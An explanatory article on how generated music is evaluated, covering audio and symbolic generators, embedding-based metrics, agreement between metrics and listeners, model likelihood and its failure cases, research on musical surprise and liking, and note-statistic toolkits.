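# Evaluating generated music: automatic metrics and listening tests

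## Why generated music is hard to score

Music generation is the use of a computer program to produce music, either from nothing or from an input such as a written description, lyrics or a melody to harmonise. People have tried it since the middle of the twentieth century, but programs that turn a sentence into a passable recording date only from about 2023. Developers can evaluate the music with automatic metrics, which are numbers computed from the output, or with listening tests. In a listening test, people either rate each clip on a scale, which gives an average called the mean opinion score (MOS), or pick the better of two clips (pairwise comparison). Automatic metrics and listening tests often give conflicting results.

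### How the systems make music

Symbolic systems generate music as a list of note events, each with a pitch, a time and a loudness. The list is usually in MIDI, the format electronic instruments use to exchange notes, and a synthesiser or a player then turns it into sound. In a common design, a neural network assigns a probability to every possible next event based on the notes so far, samples one from those probabilities, and repeats.

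Audio systems produce the recording itself. One second at CD quality holds 44,100 numbers per channel, and predicting them one at a time takes too much computation, so nearly all of these systems work on a compressed version. An encoder compresses recordings, a generator learns to produce new material in the compressed form, and a decoder turns the result back into sound. *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* (Modrzejewski, Kurkowska and Herremans, 2026) sorts most current systems into two lineages according to the kind of compressed form they use.

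MusicGen, which Meta released in 2023, represents music in compressed form as a string of tokens, which are entries from a fixed table. Its encoder cuts sound into 50 frames per second and describes each frame with four tokens, each chosen from 2,048 possibilities. A language model therefore has to produce 200 tokens for each second of music, or 6,000 for a thirty-second clip. It generates them from left to right, guided by a text prompt. Many papers use MusicGen as a baseline because Meta published the trained model.

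Stability AI's Stable Audio is an example of the second lineage, latent diffusion, which represents compressed audio as continuous numbers. During training, noise is added to the compressed recordings and the network learns to estimate it. To generate music, the system starts with pure noise and removes the estimated noise step by step, revising the whole excerpt at each step. The first version made pieces of 95 seconds, and the larger models of Stable Audio 3 (2026) reach six minutes and twenty seconds. The difference between the lineages matters for evaluation because a token model gives an exact probability for any sequence of tokens, whereas the likelihood of a diffusion model has no closed form.

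Suno and Udio are commercial services that generate whole songs, including vocals. Neither company has published a technical report, so outsiders can judge the systems only by their output. In September 2026 Suno launched a new family of models. Suno's *Introducing v6* (2026) describes them as a polished flagship (v6), a less predictable variant (v6-wild) and a faster version open to everyone (v6-mini). Suno is retiring all its older models, as it agreed to do when it settled a lawsuit with Warner Music, and has disclosed very little about the new training data (Constantin, *Suno launches AI music models trained on licensed Warner and BMG catalogue*, 2026). Sony and Universal sued within days, alleging that Suno found a roundabout way to train v6 on unlicensed music (Campbell, *Sony Music and UMG say Suno's new models still violates their copyright*, 2026). Udio has settled with Universal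 and Warner but not with Sony. On 1 December a judge gave Udio until 18 December to hand Sony a sample of its prompt and output logs (Bot Mutiny, *Udio Must Give Sony a Sample of Its Prompt Logs*, 2026).

The retirement of old models probably matters more for evaluation than the lawsuits do. Once Suno withdraws a version, nobody can run it on new prompts, and anyone who wants to repeat a published listening test of that version has only the clips the researchers kept.

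### Embeddings

Many metrics compare embeddings of clips rather than the sound itself. An embedding is a list of numbers, often several hundred, that a neural network called the encoder produces to summarise a clip. The encoder has learned some task on a large collection of audio, such as naming the sounds in a recording or filling in hidden stretches of music, and it gives similar lists to clips that are alike for the purposes of that task. In a toy version with two numbers, one piano ballad might be at (0.1, 0.9), another at (0.2, 0.8) and a techno track at (0.9, 0.1). Metrics use the distance between these points as a measure of how different the clips are. The Fréchet Audio Distance (FAD), for years the default metric for generated audio, compares a set of generated clips with a set of human-made ones in this way.

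Some encoders map text and audio into the same embedding space. CLAP is the open model most often used for this. Evaluators score how well a clip matches its prompt by measuring how close the two are in that space.

An embedding captures only the differences that mattered for the encoder's training. An encoder trained to name instruments may therefore barely separate a piano in tune from one slightly out of tune. And when a generator takes its instructions through the same embedding that later scores it, as Modrzejewski and colleagues point out, the generator and the metric can both miss the same differences.

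### No right answer, and several kinds of good

A speech recogniser's transcript can be checked word by word against what the speaker said, but music generated from a prompt such as "a slow piano piece for a rainy evening" has no single correct version to check against. Thousands of very different pieces would suit the prompt, and a program that measured the distance to any one of them would wrongly mark down the rest. *Survey on the Evaluation of Generative Models in Music* (Lerch, Arthur and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a problem common to generative systems and adds difficulties specific to music. It is unclear what counts as the "content" of a piece, and listeners want a balance of the expected and the surprising that shifts with context.

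In some tasks, the output can be compared with an original, as when a system fills a gap cut from an existing recording, or compresses a recording and restores it. Even then, it is doubtful that the original is the only correct way to fill a gap.

Without a right answer, everything hangs on what "good" is supposed to mean. At least five qualities go by that name.

Fidelity is how clean the sound is, whatever the music. Hiss, smearing and missing high frequencies all lower it, and heavy compression inside an audio system tends to remove high frequencies. Fidelity is harder to judge in music than in speech, because a distorted guitar may be a fault of the decoder or exactly what the prompt asked for, whereas everyone knows roughly what clear speech sounds like. A symbolic system has no fidelity of its own, but the synthesiser that plays its notes still affects how people judge them.

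Musicality covers melody, harmony, rhythm and coherence. It is the most commonly named target in research and also the least defined. Lerch and colleagues find that most studies reduce it to how much a listener likes a piece or finds it interesting. This combines being moved by a piece, enjoying it and judging it well made, which a trained musician can easily rate differently.

Prompt adherence is how well the output matches the prompt. If the prompt specifies a tempo or a chord sequence, a program can measure that property in the output and compare it with the request. A free-text prompt has no fixed vocabulary and may describe any property of the music, so the usual metrics give one overall score for fit. A match can also overstate how well the system follows prompts. If a model produces mostly four-four music anyway, its output will usually match a request for four-four even if the prompt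 has no effect.

Long-range structure is how a piece is organized over its full length, including whether the chorus returns and whether the ending sounds like an ending. Modrzejewski and colleagues found no accepted measure that distinguishes a coherent three-minute piece from one that sounds plausible for a few seconds at a time but has no overall form. A listening test that uses ten-second excerpts cannot distinguish them either.

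The survey by Lerch and colleagues distinguishes three senses of originality: not copying the training data, producing varied output, and being creative, which has no generally accepted definition. Copying can have legal consequences. In July 2026 the Munich Regional Court found infringement concerning six compositions in two older Suno models, though the judgment is not yet final. Copying also makes naive scoring unreliable, because a system that replayed its training set would score very well on fidelity and musicality, and perfectly on any metric that measures resemblance to human-made music.

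Improving one of these qualities can worsen another. Diffusion systems have a setting, the guidance weight, that controls how strongly each step is pushed towards the prompt. Raising it improves adherence but reduces variety, so which of two settings scores better depends on which quality the metric measures. Suno sells a polished model and an unpredictable one side by side, in effect admitting that one scale is not enough. Listeners don't reliably separate the qualities either. An inexperienced listener asked only to rate "quality" may well judge the recording when the researcher meant the composition.

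### Two uses for a score

Developers need scores for two purposes, which place very different demands on a measure. During development, they change the training data or a setting and want to know by the next morning whether the music got better. Later, when they publish, they need evidence that their system beats somebody else's.

Developers use automatic metrics to guide their work because listening tests take too long to run at every step. Suppose a team wants to compare 20 saved versions of a model, with 100 thirty-second clips from each and five listeners per clip. That makes 10,000 ratings and about 83 hours of listening, not counting the time needed to recruit listeners and screen out careless ones. A program can score the same 2,000 clips quickly, and with the same settings it will give the same scores next month. Lerch and colleagues criticize automatic metrics but accept that the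 field needs them, because well-conducted listening studies cannot follow every development step. However, when developers optimize for a metric for long enough, it tends to stop measuring what it once did (Goodhart's law).

A paper claims only once that its system is better than others, so a proper listening test is feasible for that claim. The paper that introduced MusicGen reported one, with ratings of overall quality and relevance to the prompt, alongside three automatic scores. But metrics meant for steering development tend to end up in results tables too, as evidence of superiority, though perhaps no one has checked them for that use. Studies also differ so much in how they measure that Lerch and colleagues call comparing them essentially impossible.

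### Checking a metric against listeners

Researchers usually check a metric by scoring the same music with the metric and with listeners, then computing the correlation between the two sets of scores, a number from −1 to 1. A correlation of 1 means the scores agree perfectly, 0 means one set doesn't help predict the other, and −1 means they are exactly opposed. For a distance such as FAD, where lower is better, a good result is negative unless the researchers flip the sign. Three versions of this correlation are in common use.

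Pearson correlation measures how closely a plot of metric scores against listener ratings follows a straight line. It uses the actual values, so a single extreme clip can change it a lot. Spearman correlation replaces the values with ranks (best, second best and so on) and then computes Pearson on those. It reaches 1 whenever the two orderings match, even if the relation is curved. Kendall correlation compares how the metric and the listeners order each pair of clips. With no ties, it is the share of pairs on which they agree minus the share on which they disagree, so a value of 0.2 means they agree on 60% of pairs.

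It matters just as much what the points are. In system-level agreement each point is a whole system, with its scores averaged over many clips. In clip-level agreement each point is one clip. A metric can do well on the first and terribly on the second, as in this made-up case of three systems with two clips each:

| System | Clip | Listeners' rating (1–5) | Metric (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | first | 2.0 | 60 |
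| A | second | 4.0 | 40 |
| B | first | 2.5 | 65 |
| B | second | 4.5 | 45 |
| C | first | 3.0 | 70 |
| C | second | 5.0 | 50 |

The three systems average 3.0, 3.5 and 4.0 from listeners and 50, 55 and 60 from the metric, so the Pearson, Spearman and Kendall coefficients all equal 1 at system level. Within every system, however, the metric gives the higher score to the clip that listeners rated lower. Across the six clips, Pearson is −0.71, Spearman −0.54 and Kendall −0.20.

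A metric could rank systems correctly but misrank clips from the same system. Suppose the metric rewards clean sound, and system C has both the best decoder and the best composer. C would then get the highest score and also make the best music. But if the sparse clips from each system sound cleanest and bore listeners, the metric would favor the worse clips. Someone choosing between systems A and C could trust this metric, but someone who generated two clips with C and kept the higher-scoring one would discard the better music.

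Real gaps between song-level and system-level correlations are usually smaller. SongBench, a 2026 benchmark whose automatic judge was trained on expert annotations, reached a Spearman correlation with experts' structure scores of 0.824 per song and 0.893 per system, according to Modrzejewski and colleagues. The system-level correlation is expected to be higher because averaging over many clips cancels much of the random error in both the judge's and the experts' scores. But it also rests on far fewer data points. With three systems, for example, there are only six possible orderings, so a random ranking would match the listeners' ranking one time in six.

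### Can listeners be the yardstick?

All of this treats listeners' judgements as the truth that a metric should approximate. Many researchers think this is unavoidable because whether a piece is beautiful, useful or creative is a value judgement, with no further fact behind people's responses to measure. On this view, a metric that contradicts a careful listening test is wrong.

Others reply that human opinion is too unreliable to be the only measure. Lerch and colleagues report both positions and describe several problems that support the second: musical training changes people's judgements, the traits they rate are personal and depend on context, and no standard fixes the questions or the scales. Unreliable ratings also limit how closely any metric can correlate with them. If two equally large panels hear the same clips and their average ratings correlate at only 0.6, even a metric that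 captured their shared judgement perfectly would correlate with either panel at only about 0.77 (the square root of 0.6).

If listeners disagree because they are inattentive or the question is vague, more listeners and better wording will help. If they disagree because their tastes differ, extra listeners only make the average rating more precise, and that average may not describe any one listener's opinion. Modrzejewski and colleagues lean towards treating differences in taste as meaningful, and argue that low agreement among raters does not by itself invalidate a comparison between systems.

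Some faults in generated music can be detected without a listening panel. Yang and Lerch compared generated music with human-made music on simple properties, such as pitch range and the number of different pitches, and found that the models of the time could fail to reproduce even these. Such a failure might have lowered a panel's average rating, but developers could not have learned from the rating alone what to fix.

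## Model likelihood as a measure of quality

A model that generates music token by token can also assign a probability, called the likelihood, to any piece in its token format, including pieces it did not generate. Computing the likelihood takes one pass through the model and requires neither listeners nor a reference set of human-made music, so it would be a very easy way to evaluate music if more likely pieces were also better.

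### Loss and perplexity

To score a piece, a program feeds the model the tokens in order and records the probability that the model gave to each one, based on those before it. The product of these probabilities is the likelihood. Even for a short piece it is a minute number, so researchers work with its negative logarithm, the loss:

loss = −[log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + … + log p(x_T | x₁, …, x_T−1)]

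Here x₁ to x_T are the tokens and the bar means "given". Natural logarithms give the loss in nats, and base 2 gives it in bits (one nat is about 1.44 bits). If a model gives three successive notes the probabilities 0.5, 0.25 and 0.1, their losses are 0.69, 1.39 and 2.30 nats, which total 4.38 and average 1.46 per note. Perplexity is e raised to the loss per token in nats, here 4.3. A uniform choice among 4.3 notes would have the same average loss.

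Researchers have hoped to measure a model's quality by its loss on human music it never saw in training, and a single clip's quality by the model's loss on that clip.

The idea that a model with lower loss generates better music has some theoretical support. Training lowers the loss, and a model whose probabilities exactly matched those of real music would have the lowest possible loss and generate perfect samples. In base 2, the loss is also the number of bits needed to compress the data losslessly using a code built from the model's probabilities. The idea that a more probable piece is a better one comes from work on text, where evaluators often treat the sequence a language model finds more probable as the better one.

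Losses are comparable only between models that use the same tokens. *Music Transformer* (Huang, Vaswani and colleagues, 2018) reported a loss of 0.335 per token on Bach chorales and 1.835 on piano performances, for closely related versions of one model. These figures don't show that the model modelled Bach better, because the two datasets were tokenized differently. A chorale token is the pitch of one voice at one sixteenth-note step, so a held note repeats the same token and is easy to predict, whereas the piano tokens include timing in steps of ten milliseconds and 32 levels of loudness.

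### Good likelihood, terrible output

A low loss does not guarantee good output, even in principle. Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015), in *A note on the evaluation of generative models*, set out the argument for images, and it carries over to music directly. Take an excellent model p and a hopeless one q that produces only noise. Build a third model that uses q 99% of the time and p the remaining 1%. Its probability for a piece x is

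0.01 p(x) + 0.99 q(x), which is at least 0.01 p(x).

A model that samples from p one time in 100 and emits noise the other 99 gives every piece at least a hundredth of the probability that p does, so its loss exceeds that of p by at most ln 100, or about 4.6 nats. This limit applies to the whole piece, however long it is, whereas the loss itself grows with length. At 1.835 nats per token, a stretch of 2,048 piano tokens has a total loss of about 3,760 nats, and adding 4.6 raises the loss per token to 1.837. That is still lower than the 1.861 of the plain Transformer that Huang and colleagues used as a baseline.

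The penalty is so small because the mixture picks between p and q only once per piece. The opening notes of a real piece almost rule out the noise model, and from then on the mixture predicts almost exactly as p does. Theis and colleagues point out that, for the same reason, such a mixture could still fill in the missing part of an image well. A musical version would continue a human opening properly but produce noise when starting from nothing.

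A model with a high loss can also generate convincing music. A lookup table that replays its training pieces does this, but it gives almost no probability to any piece it hasn't stored, so its loss on new music is very high. If the lookup table replaces the noise in the mixture, the output is convincing 99% of the time, and the loss again rises by no more than 4.6 nats. Mixing can therefore make any model's samples much better or much worse while hardly changing its loss.

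These mixtures show that loss alone cannot guarantee quality, but nobody trains models like them, so the two may still go together in the models people actually build. The evidence from images is mixed. Theis and colleagues cite a 2013 study by Gerhard and colleagues in which models with better likelihood were also better at fooling human observers, though the study used small image patches and its models were all trained to minimise the same kind of loss. *Information Theoretic Learning for Diffusion Models with Warm Start* (2025) reported that image models with better likelihood often have slightly worse FID scores. However, FID is the image counterpart of the Fréchet Audio Distance, so that result only compares one automatic metric with another.

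### Lower loss within one family of models

The best-known evidence for loss as a measure of musical quality is the listening test in *Music Transformer*, which also contains evidence against it. Huang and colleagues trained several networks on about 1,100 competition piano performances stored as MIDI. One was an LSTM, an older design that reads a sequence while keeping a running memory. Another was the baseline Transformer, which can directly access every earlier token. Their own version of the Transformer added relative attention, which lets the network use the distance between two tokens as well as their positions.

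Participants heard two continuations of the same short opening, each from a different source, and said which was more musical. The four sources were the three models and real performances. Each source had ten continuations, and three people compared each pair of continuations, which gave 30 comparisons for every pair of sources and 180 overall.

| Model | Loss per token (nats) | Wins, ties and losses over all its comparisons |
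|---|---|---|
| Relative-attention Transformer | 1.835 | 52, 6, 32 |
| Baseline Transformer | 1.861 | 17, 4, 69 |
| LSTM | 1.969 | 39, 6, 45 |

Of the two Transformers, the one with lower loss produced better music. The relative-attention version won 23 of their 30 direct comparisons and lost 6, a clear result given that its loss was only 0.026 nats lower. Relative attention also lowered the loss on Bach chorales, where its samples kept to the timing grid and the baseline's did not.

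The LSTM did not fit this pattern. Its loss was 0.108 nats worse than the baseline's, a gap four times as large, yet it won 22 of their direct comparisons and lost 5. After correction for the number of tests, that result was not statistically significant, but the LSTM's advantage over all comparisons was. Ranking by loss therefore agreed with the comparisons for two variants of one architecture but not for a model of another kind.

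The test was small, with only ten pairs of excerpts behind the thirty comparisons between two models. The excerpts lasted only 10 to 15 seconds because the baseline deteriorated beyond its training length, so listeners had little chance to hear the long-range structure that relative attention was meant to improve. Loss seems to be a reasonable guide for a developer adjusting one model, but a poor basis for claims about someone else's model.

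### Noise that lowers the loss

Scoring single clips by their loss has worked less well. Li, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Noise Lowers the Loss*, tested it by damaging music and checking whether the loss went up. They replaced part of each 15-second clip with white noise, starting five seconds in so that the model had some music as context. The noise lasted 0.1, 0.2, 1, 2, 3 or 4 seconds, and they matched its loudness to the clip. The music consisted of 20 songs from MusicGen's training data, 140 clips MusicGen had generated, and 78 classical pieces unlike most of its training data. Four versions of MusicGen, with 300 million to 3.3 billion parameters, scored the clean and damaged clips.

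The longer the noise, the further the loss fell below that of the undamaged clip, even though any listener would call four seconds of static a defect. Very short bursts barely changed the loss. Across about 78 combinations of model, dataset and noise length, the correlation between noise length and change in loss was stronger than −0.85. YuE, another token-based model, showed the same trend on the songs from MusicGen's training data and on the classical pieces. On YuE's own output, noise length made no significant difference, but every damaged clip had a lower loss than the clean original.

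The loss of each successive token shows how this happens. Li and colleagues describe three stages:

- **Peak.** For roughly the first 100 milliseconds, or five time steps, the loss shoots up, because noise is an improbable continuation of music.
- **Assimilation.** The loss then drops quickly and stays low for as long as the noise lasts, whatever music came before it.
- **Recovery.** When the music returns, the loss swings unsteadily around its normal level.

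During a 0.1-second burst of white noise, the model's loss is high throughout. A four-second burst begins with the same brief peak, but the loss is low for the remaining 3.9 seconds, so the total falls. White noise is random from one sample to the next, but it sounds the same throughout, which makes it easier for the model to predict than real music. Monotonous texture therefore lowers a clip's average loss, and choosing the output with the lowest loss could mean choosing the one with the most hiss.

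Li and colleagues repeated the experiment by shuffling segments of the music instead of adding noise, which changes only the order of the material. Segments ranged from a single time step (20 milliseconds) to 200 steps (four seconds). Shuffling very short segments raised the loss sharply. Shuffling long ones left it close to that of the original, even though the phrases were now in the wrong order. They did not ask listeners how bad the shuffled clips sounded, and some clips with longer segments may have been tolerable. Still, loss is not a good measure of a piece's coherence if it hardly changes when phrases are reordered.

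### Why the most predictable music is not the best liked

Even if a model tracked musical form perfectly and wasn't confused by hiss, low loss would still be a doubtful target, because people don't simply prefer what they can predict. Psychologists have studied this with almost the same mathematics. *Predictive uncertainty in auditory sequence processing* defines the surprise, or information content, of a note as −log₂ of its probability, which is the loss of one token in bits. Psychologists also use entropy, the average surprise expected before the next note arrives. Entropy is low when a model puts nearly all its probability on one continuation and high when many seem equally likely.

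In 1960 the psychologist Daniel Berlyne proposed that people enjoy moderate complexity most and are bored by less and put off by more, so that liking follows an inverted U. For a long time the evidence was patchy. Chmiel and Schubert reviewed 57 studies and found the full inverted U in only 15, according to *Relationships Between Surprise, Liking, and Error Perception in Musical Listening* (Korkor, Noreika and colleagues, 2025). In another 35, liking only rose or only fell with complexity, which would fit one half of the curve. Many of these studies used rough or arbitrary measures of complexity.

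*Predictability and uncertainty in the pleasure of music* (Gold, Pearce and colleagues, 2019) replaced those measures with IDyOM, a statistical model of melody trained on 903 folk songs and Bach chorale melodies. IDyOM computed the surprise and entropy of 55 real melodies, each about 30 seconds long and played by an unaccompanied synthesised flute. The analysis covered 43 listeners, who rated each melody from 1 to 7, and excluded trials in which the listener recognised the tune.

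Liking followed an inverted U for both surprise and entropy, but the curve was slight. For surprise, a curved model explained 26.3% of the variation in ratings, including differences between listeners, compared with 25.3% for a straight-line model. The fitted coefficients (−0.21 for the linear term and −0.09 for the squared one) put the peak about 1.2 standard deviations below the average surprise. Listeners therefore liked fairly predictable melodies best, and liking fell mostly on the more surprising side of the peak. Individuals varied a lot, and only 31 of the 43 had a curve that bent downwards at all.

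In a second experiment, 27 new listeners heard 12 of the melodies seven times each. This time the best-fitting curve of liking against surprise had no overall slope, so liking peaked in the middle of the surprise range. Repetition lowered liking but did not shift the curve.

The effect of surprise on pleasure also seems to depend on how certain the listener was beforehand. *Uncertainty and surprise jointly predict musical pleasure* (Cheung, Harrison and colleagues, 2019) used a machine-learning model to compute the surprise and uncertainty of 80,000 chords from 745 successful US pop songs. Listeners gave high pleasure ratings to chords that broke a confident expectation and to chords that met expectations when the context had left listeners unsure. Gold and colleagues found a similar interaction, though it fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06).

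Newer studies agree more on the inverted U than on how entropy and surprise interact. Mas-Herrero and Marco-Pallarés (2025), in *Predictive processes shape individual musical preferences*, asked two large samples of people to choose between melodies and found the inverted U again. But people preferred small surprises in low-entropy melodies and larger ones in high-entropy melodies, roughly the reverse of the 2019 result. Bellmann, Hoeschele and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences for pitch sequence complexity are consistent with an inverted U-shape*, let 32 people and 12 budgerigars move between spots that triggered one of three kinds of rapid tone sequence. Both species stayed longest per visit with the moderately complex kind. People averaged 6.3 seconds with it, against 5.5 for a fixed repeating pattern and 6.1 for random tones. The sequences were bursts of 22-millisecond tones, so they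 were not much like music.

Korkor and colleagues found no inverted-U relationship between predictability and liking. In their first experiment, 182 people rated short melodies in which a program had replaced one note with a more or less probable one. Participants liked the original, most predictable versions best, and their ratings fell as the replacement note became less probable. A second experiment, which included melodies the participants hadn't heard before, gave the same result, so familiarity did not explain the preference.

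The difference may lie in the kind of surprise. Gold and colleagues compared whole melodies by composers who had chosen the unusual notes deliberately. Korkor and colleagues put a foreign note into a simple tune and told participants that a "student improviser" might have made mistakes. In their first experiment, participants heard a note as an error about half the time when its surprise was 6.8 bits, a probability just under 1%. Participants in a third experiment, which used jazz, were more forgiving. The same amount of surprise can please listeners in one setting and sound like a mistake in another, and the loss alone does not distinguish the two cases.

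Pearson correlation can also miss a curved relation between loss and liking. For example, if five clips have losses of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 and listeners rate them 2, 3, 4, 3 and 2, loss fully determines the rating, but the correlation is exactly zero. A metric that has no correlation with ratings may therefore still help predict them, though not through a rule such as "lower is better".

### Using the whole curve

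Li, Liu and Wang later returned to the problem in *Do Music Generative Models Understand Musical Qualities?* (2026), testing whether more of that information could be recovered. They used MusicGen to score clips from five collections of human judgements. Experts rated clips or whole songs on a scale for MusicEval and SongEval, while people chose between two clips at a time for AIME, MusicPrefs and Music Arena.

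The average loss of a clip said almost nothing about its rating on MusicEval (r = −0.02) and little elsewhere. Li and colleagues then trained small neural networks to predict the ratings from three richer inputs. One was the loss at every time step, another the entropy at every time step. The last came from a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses MusicGen's internal activity as 4,096 features, of which only a few are active at once and each tends to match one musical concept. These are the Pearson correlations with human judgements when the smallest MusicGen supplied the inputs:

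| Input | MusicEval | SongEval | AIME | MusicPrefs | Music Arena |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | −0.02 | 0.24 | −0.10 | −0.30 | −0.08 |
| Loss curve | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.95 | 0.66 |
| Entropy curve | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.94 | 0.66 |
| Internal features | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| All three | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.94 | 0.79 |

The internal features did most of the work, and adding the curves to them rarely helped. The comparison with average loss is a little unfair, since a single number fitted with a straight line is up against networks that learned from thousands of human judgements. That training also gives up the main attraction of likelihood, which was that it needed no listeners. (The networks beat Meta's Audiobox Aesthetics as well, but Audiobox had no training on these collections.)

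Loss and entropy correlate somewhat with ratings even without a trained network. On 270 MusicEval clips, Li and colleagues sorted moments by whether the loss and the entropy were high or low for that clip. Clips with more moments of low entropy and high loss, where MusicGen made a confident prediction and got it wrong, had lower ratings (r = −0.18). Clips with more moments where both were high had higher ratings (r = 0.29). Averaging the loss minus the entropy over a clip gave r = 0.30, a modest correlation but far better than that of the loss alone.

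This does not fit well with the results of Cheung and colleagues, whose listeners enjoyed having a confident expectation broken, and fits better with those of Mas-Herrero and Marco-Pallarés. But an unexpected chord in a hit song is a composer's choice, whereas an unexpected 20-millisecond token in generated audio is often a glitch. Li and colleagues regard these confident misses as a sign of audible distortion. The internal features support that reading. A professional producer listened to the passages behind the most negative ones and described high-frequency noise, harsh percussion and bad vocals. The predictors therefore probably measure fidelity at least in part, although Li and colleagues had kept only the ratings closest to musicality.

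The very high correlations on MusicPrefs need particular caution, and those on Music Arena need somewhat less. Each clip in these two collections appeared in only one comparison, which is too little to rate it. Li and colleagues therefore rated each generating system with Elo, the chess rating scheme, and gave every clip its system's rating plus a small adjustment for its own win or loss. If two clips from one system faced the same opponent and one won while the other lost, their ratings end up 16 points apart. On the usual chess scale, a 16-point lead means winning about 52% of the time.

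The number to be predicted is thus mostly a property of the system. Li and colleagues also divided the clips within each system, so every system could appear in both the training and the test clips. A network could therefore score very well by recognising each system from the texture of its sound and returning that system's average, without judging any music. The plain loss curve reaches 0.95 on MusicPrefs and only 0.55 to 0.66 everywhere else, which suggests that this may be happening. MusicEval, SongEval and AIME are better evidence because their targets come from judgements of the individual clip or song, but even there, knowing the system would help. Keeping whole systems out of the training data or computing the correlation within each system could show whether the network judges the music or recognises the system, but Li and colleagues report neither.

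## Statistics of the notes and of the performance

Unlike likelihood, note statistics can be computed without a model. A program counts simple properties of the notes, such as how many different pitches a melody uses, and developers compare the counts with those for human-made music. The method suits symbolic music, which already lists the notes. For a recording, a transcription program would have to extract them first.

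### What the programs count

Many pitch statistics ignore the octave. All the Cs on a keyboard belong to one pitch class, all the C sharps to another, and so on up to twelve. A pitch-class histogram gives the share of a piece's notes in each class, and its entropy measures how evenly the piece uses them:

pitch-class entropy = −Σ P(i) log₂ P(i)

Here P(i) is the share of notes in class i, and the sum runs over all twelve classes. Entropy ranges from 0 bits for a piece that repeats one note to log₂ 12, or about 3.58 bits, for a piece that uses all the classes equally.

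These are some other common descriptors:

| Descriptor | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Pitch range | Semitones between the lowest and the highest note |
| Average interval | Semitones between one note and the next |
| Scale consistency | Share of notes that belong to the best-fitting major or minor scale |
| Note-length histogram | Share of quarter notes, eighth notes and so on |
| Inter-onset interval | Time from the start of one note to the start of the next |
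| Polyphony | Average number of pitches sounding at once, leaving out silences |
| Transition matrix | How often each pitch class (or note length) follows each other one |

Two free toolkits compute most of these statistics. *On the evaluation of generative models in music* (Yang and Lerch, 2018) introduced MGEval, which handles single-line melodies with a fixed number of bars. *MusPy* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2020) introduced a Python library of the same name, which also accepts music with several notes at once.

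High or low values are not good or bad in themselves. MusPy's documentation recommends its metrics for comparing generated samples with the training data. Some papers use such metrics more to rank systems. *XMusic* (2025) reported "clear advantages" over a rival system on pitch-class entropy, empty beats and a groove measure, and took them as proof that its method works. *Equipping Pretrained Unconditional Music Transformers with Instrument and Genre Controls* (2023) instead counted values closer to those of real music as better, which is easier to defend.

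Higher scale consistency doesn't necessarily mean better music. Notes spread evenly over all twelve pitch classes score 7/12, or 0.58, and a nursery rhyme usually scores 1. But a piece that spends half its time in C major and half in E major, using the notes of each scale equally, scores only 0.71 without a wrong note, because no single scale contains all the notes of both halves.

The human reference data can also have oddities. In the Lakh MIDI Dataset, a collection of more than 170,000 songs, Dong and colleagues found peaks at tempos of 100 and 120 beats per minute. These peaks may come from default settings in music programs, in which case a generator that matched them would be imitating the software.

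### A scale and its shuffle

Take a rising C major scale of eight equally long notes, from C up to the next C. C appears twice and the other six notes once each, so one pitch class has a share of 1/4 and six have 1/8:

entropy = (1/4 × 2) + 6 × (1/8 × 3) = 0.5 + 2.25 = 2.75 bits

Playing the same notes in the order C, B, D, A, E, high C, F, G turns the smooth scale into a series of awkward leaps, but the entropy is still 2.75 bits. Scale consistency (1), pitch range (12 semitones), note lengths and inter-onset intervals don't change either.

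Descriptors based on neighbouring notes do detect the change. The average interval, ignoring direction, rises from 1.7 semitones to 7, and the transition matrix is different. But these descriptors don't capture the order of whole phrases. C–D–E–C–G–A–C and C–G–A–C–D–E–C contain the same steps from one note to the next, so their transition matrices are identical.

The descriptors in the table lose metre and harmony in the same way. Moving every note half a beat later puts the accents in the wrong places but changes none of the descriptors. An F sharp in C major counts as outside the scale whether it is a slip or the note that leads into a G major chord. Copied training data still scores perfectly, as it does on any measure of resemblance.

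### Comparing two collections

Averages can also hide differences between collections. If half the human melodies span 8 semitones and the other half 16, a generator whose melodies all span 12 has the same average pitch range. Yang and Lerch therefore compare distributions, one descriptor at a time:

1. Compute the descriptor for every piece in a human collection and a generated one.
2. Measure the distance between every two human pieces. These are the intra-set distances, and 100 melodies give 4,950 of them. For a descriptor that is a single number, the distance is just the difference. For a histogram or matrix, it is the Euclidean distance.
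3. Measure the distance between every human piece and every generated piece. These are the inter-set distances, 10,000 for two sets of 100.
4. Smooth each list of distances into a curve by placing a small bell curve on every value and adding them up (kernel density estimation).
5. Compare the two curves.

If the generated melodies differ from human ones only as much as human ones differ from each other, the curves coincide. Yang and Lerch measure the match in two ways. With p for the human intra-set curve and q for the inter-set curve,

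Kullback–Leibler divergence = ∫ p(x) log [p(x)/q(x)] dx

overlapping area = ∫ min[p(x), q(x)] dx

The divergence is 0 for identical curves and has no upper limit, and swapping p and q changes it. The overlapping area runs from 0 for curves that don't overlap to 1 for identical curves.

Yang and Lerch tried the procedure on two versions of MidiNet, an early melody generator. The second version had an extra training objective that pushed its output towards patterns in the training data. Each version extended 100 one-bar openings to eight bars, and the researchers compared the results with 100 training melodies.

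| Descriptor | Divergence, version 1 | Divergence, version 2 | Overlap, version 1 | Overlap, version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of notes | 1.058 | 0.009 | 0.081 | 0.693 |
| Average interval | 1.096 | 0.217 | 0.198 | 0.443 |
| Pitch range | 0.502 | 0.453 | 0.164 | 0.400 |
| Pitch-class histogram | 0.012 | 0.016 | 0.563 | 0.814 |

The second version was closer to the training data on almost every feature. On the pitch-class histogram, however, the divergence got slightly worse while the overlap improved a lot. Yang and Lerch attribute this to the divergence, which in their calculation barely changes when one of two curves of the same shape is shifted. Because the overlap can also mislead when two curves have the same centre but different shapes, Yang and Lerch recommend reporting both measures.

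Comparing distances instead of the descriptors themselves can also miss a broken generator that produces one melody over and over. Suppose a descriptor follows a normal distribution in human music, and the repeated melody lies one standard deviation from the human average. Its distances to the human melodies then have almost the same distribution as the distances among the human melodies, and the curves overlap by about 95%. The intra-set distances of the generated collection, which Yang and Lerch also report, would reveal the fault because they would all be zero.

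Comparing distances within and between the two sets would not expose copying. If the generator reproduces each of the 100 human melodies once, the generated set is exactly as varied as the human one. The only trace is that 100 of the 10,000 inter-set distances, those between each original and its copy, are zero.

Yang and Lerch wanted these statistics to give developers a reproducible way to find out which basic properties a model gets wrong. They did not claim to measure beauty or creativity, advised against using the numbers to rank systems by quality, and regarded listening as the final test.

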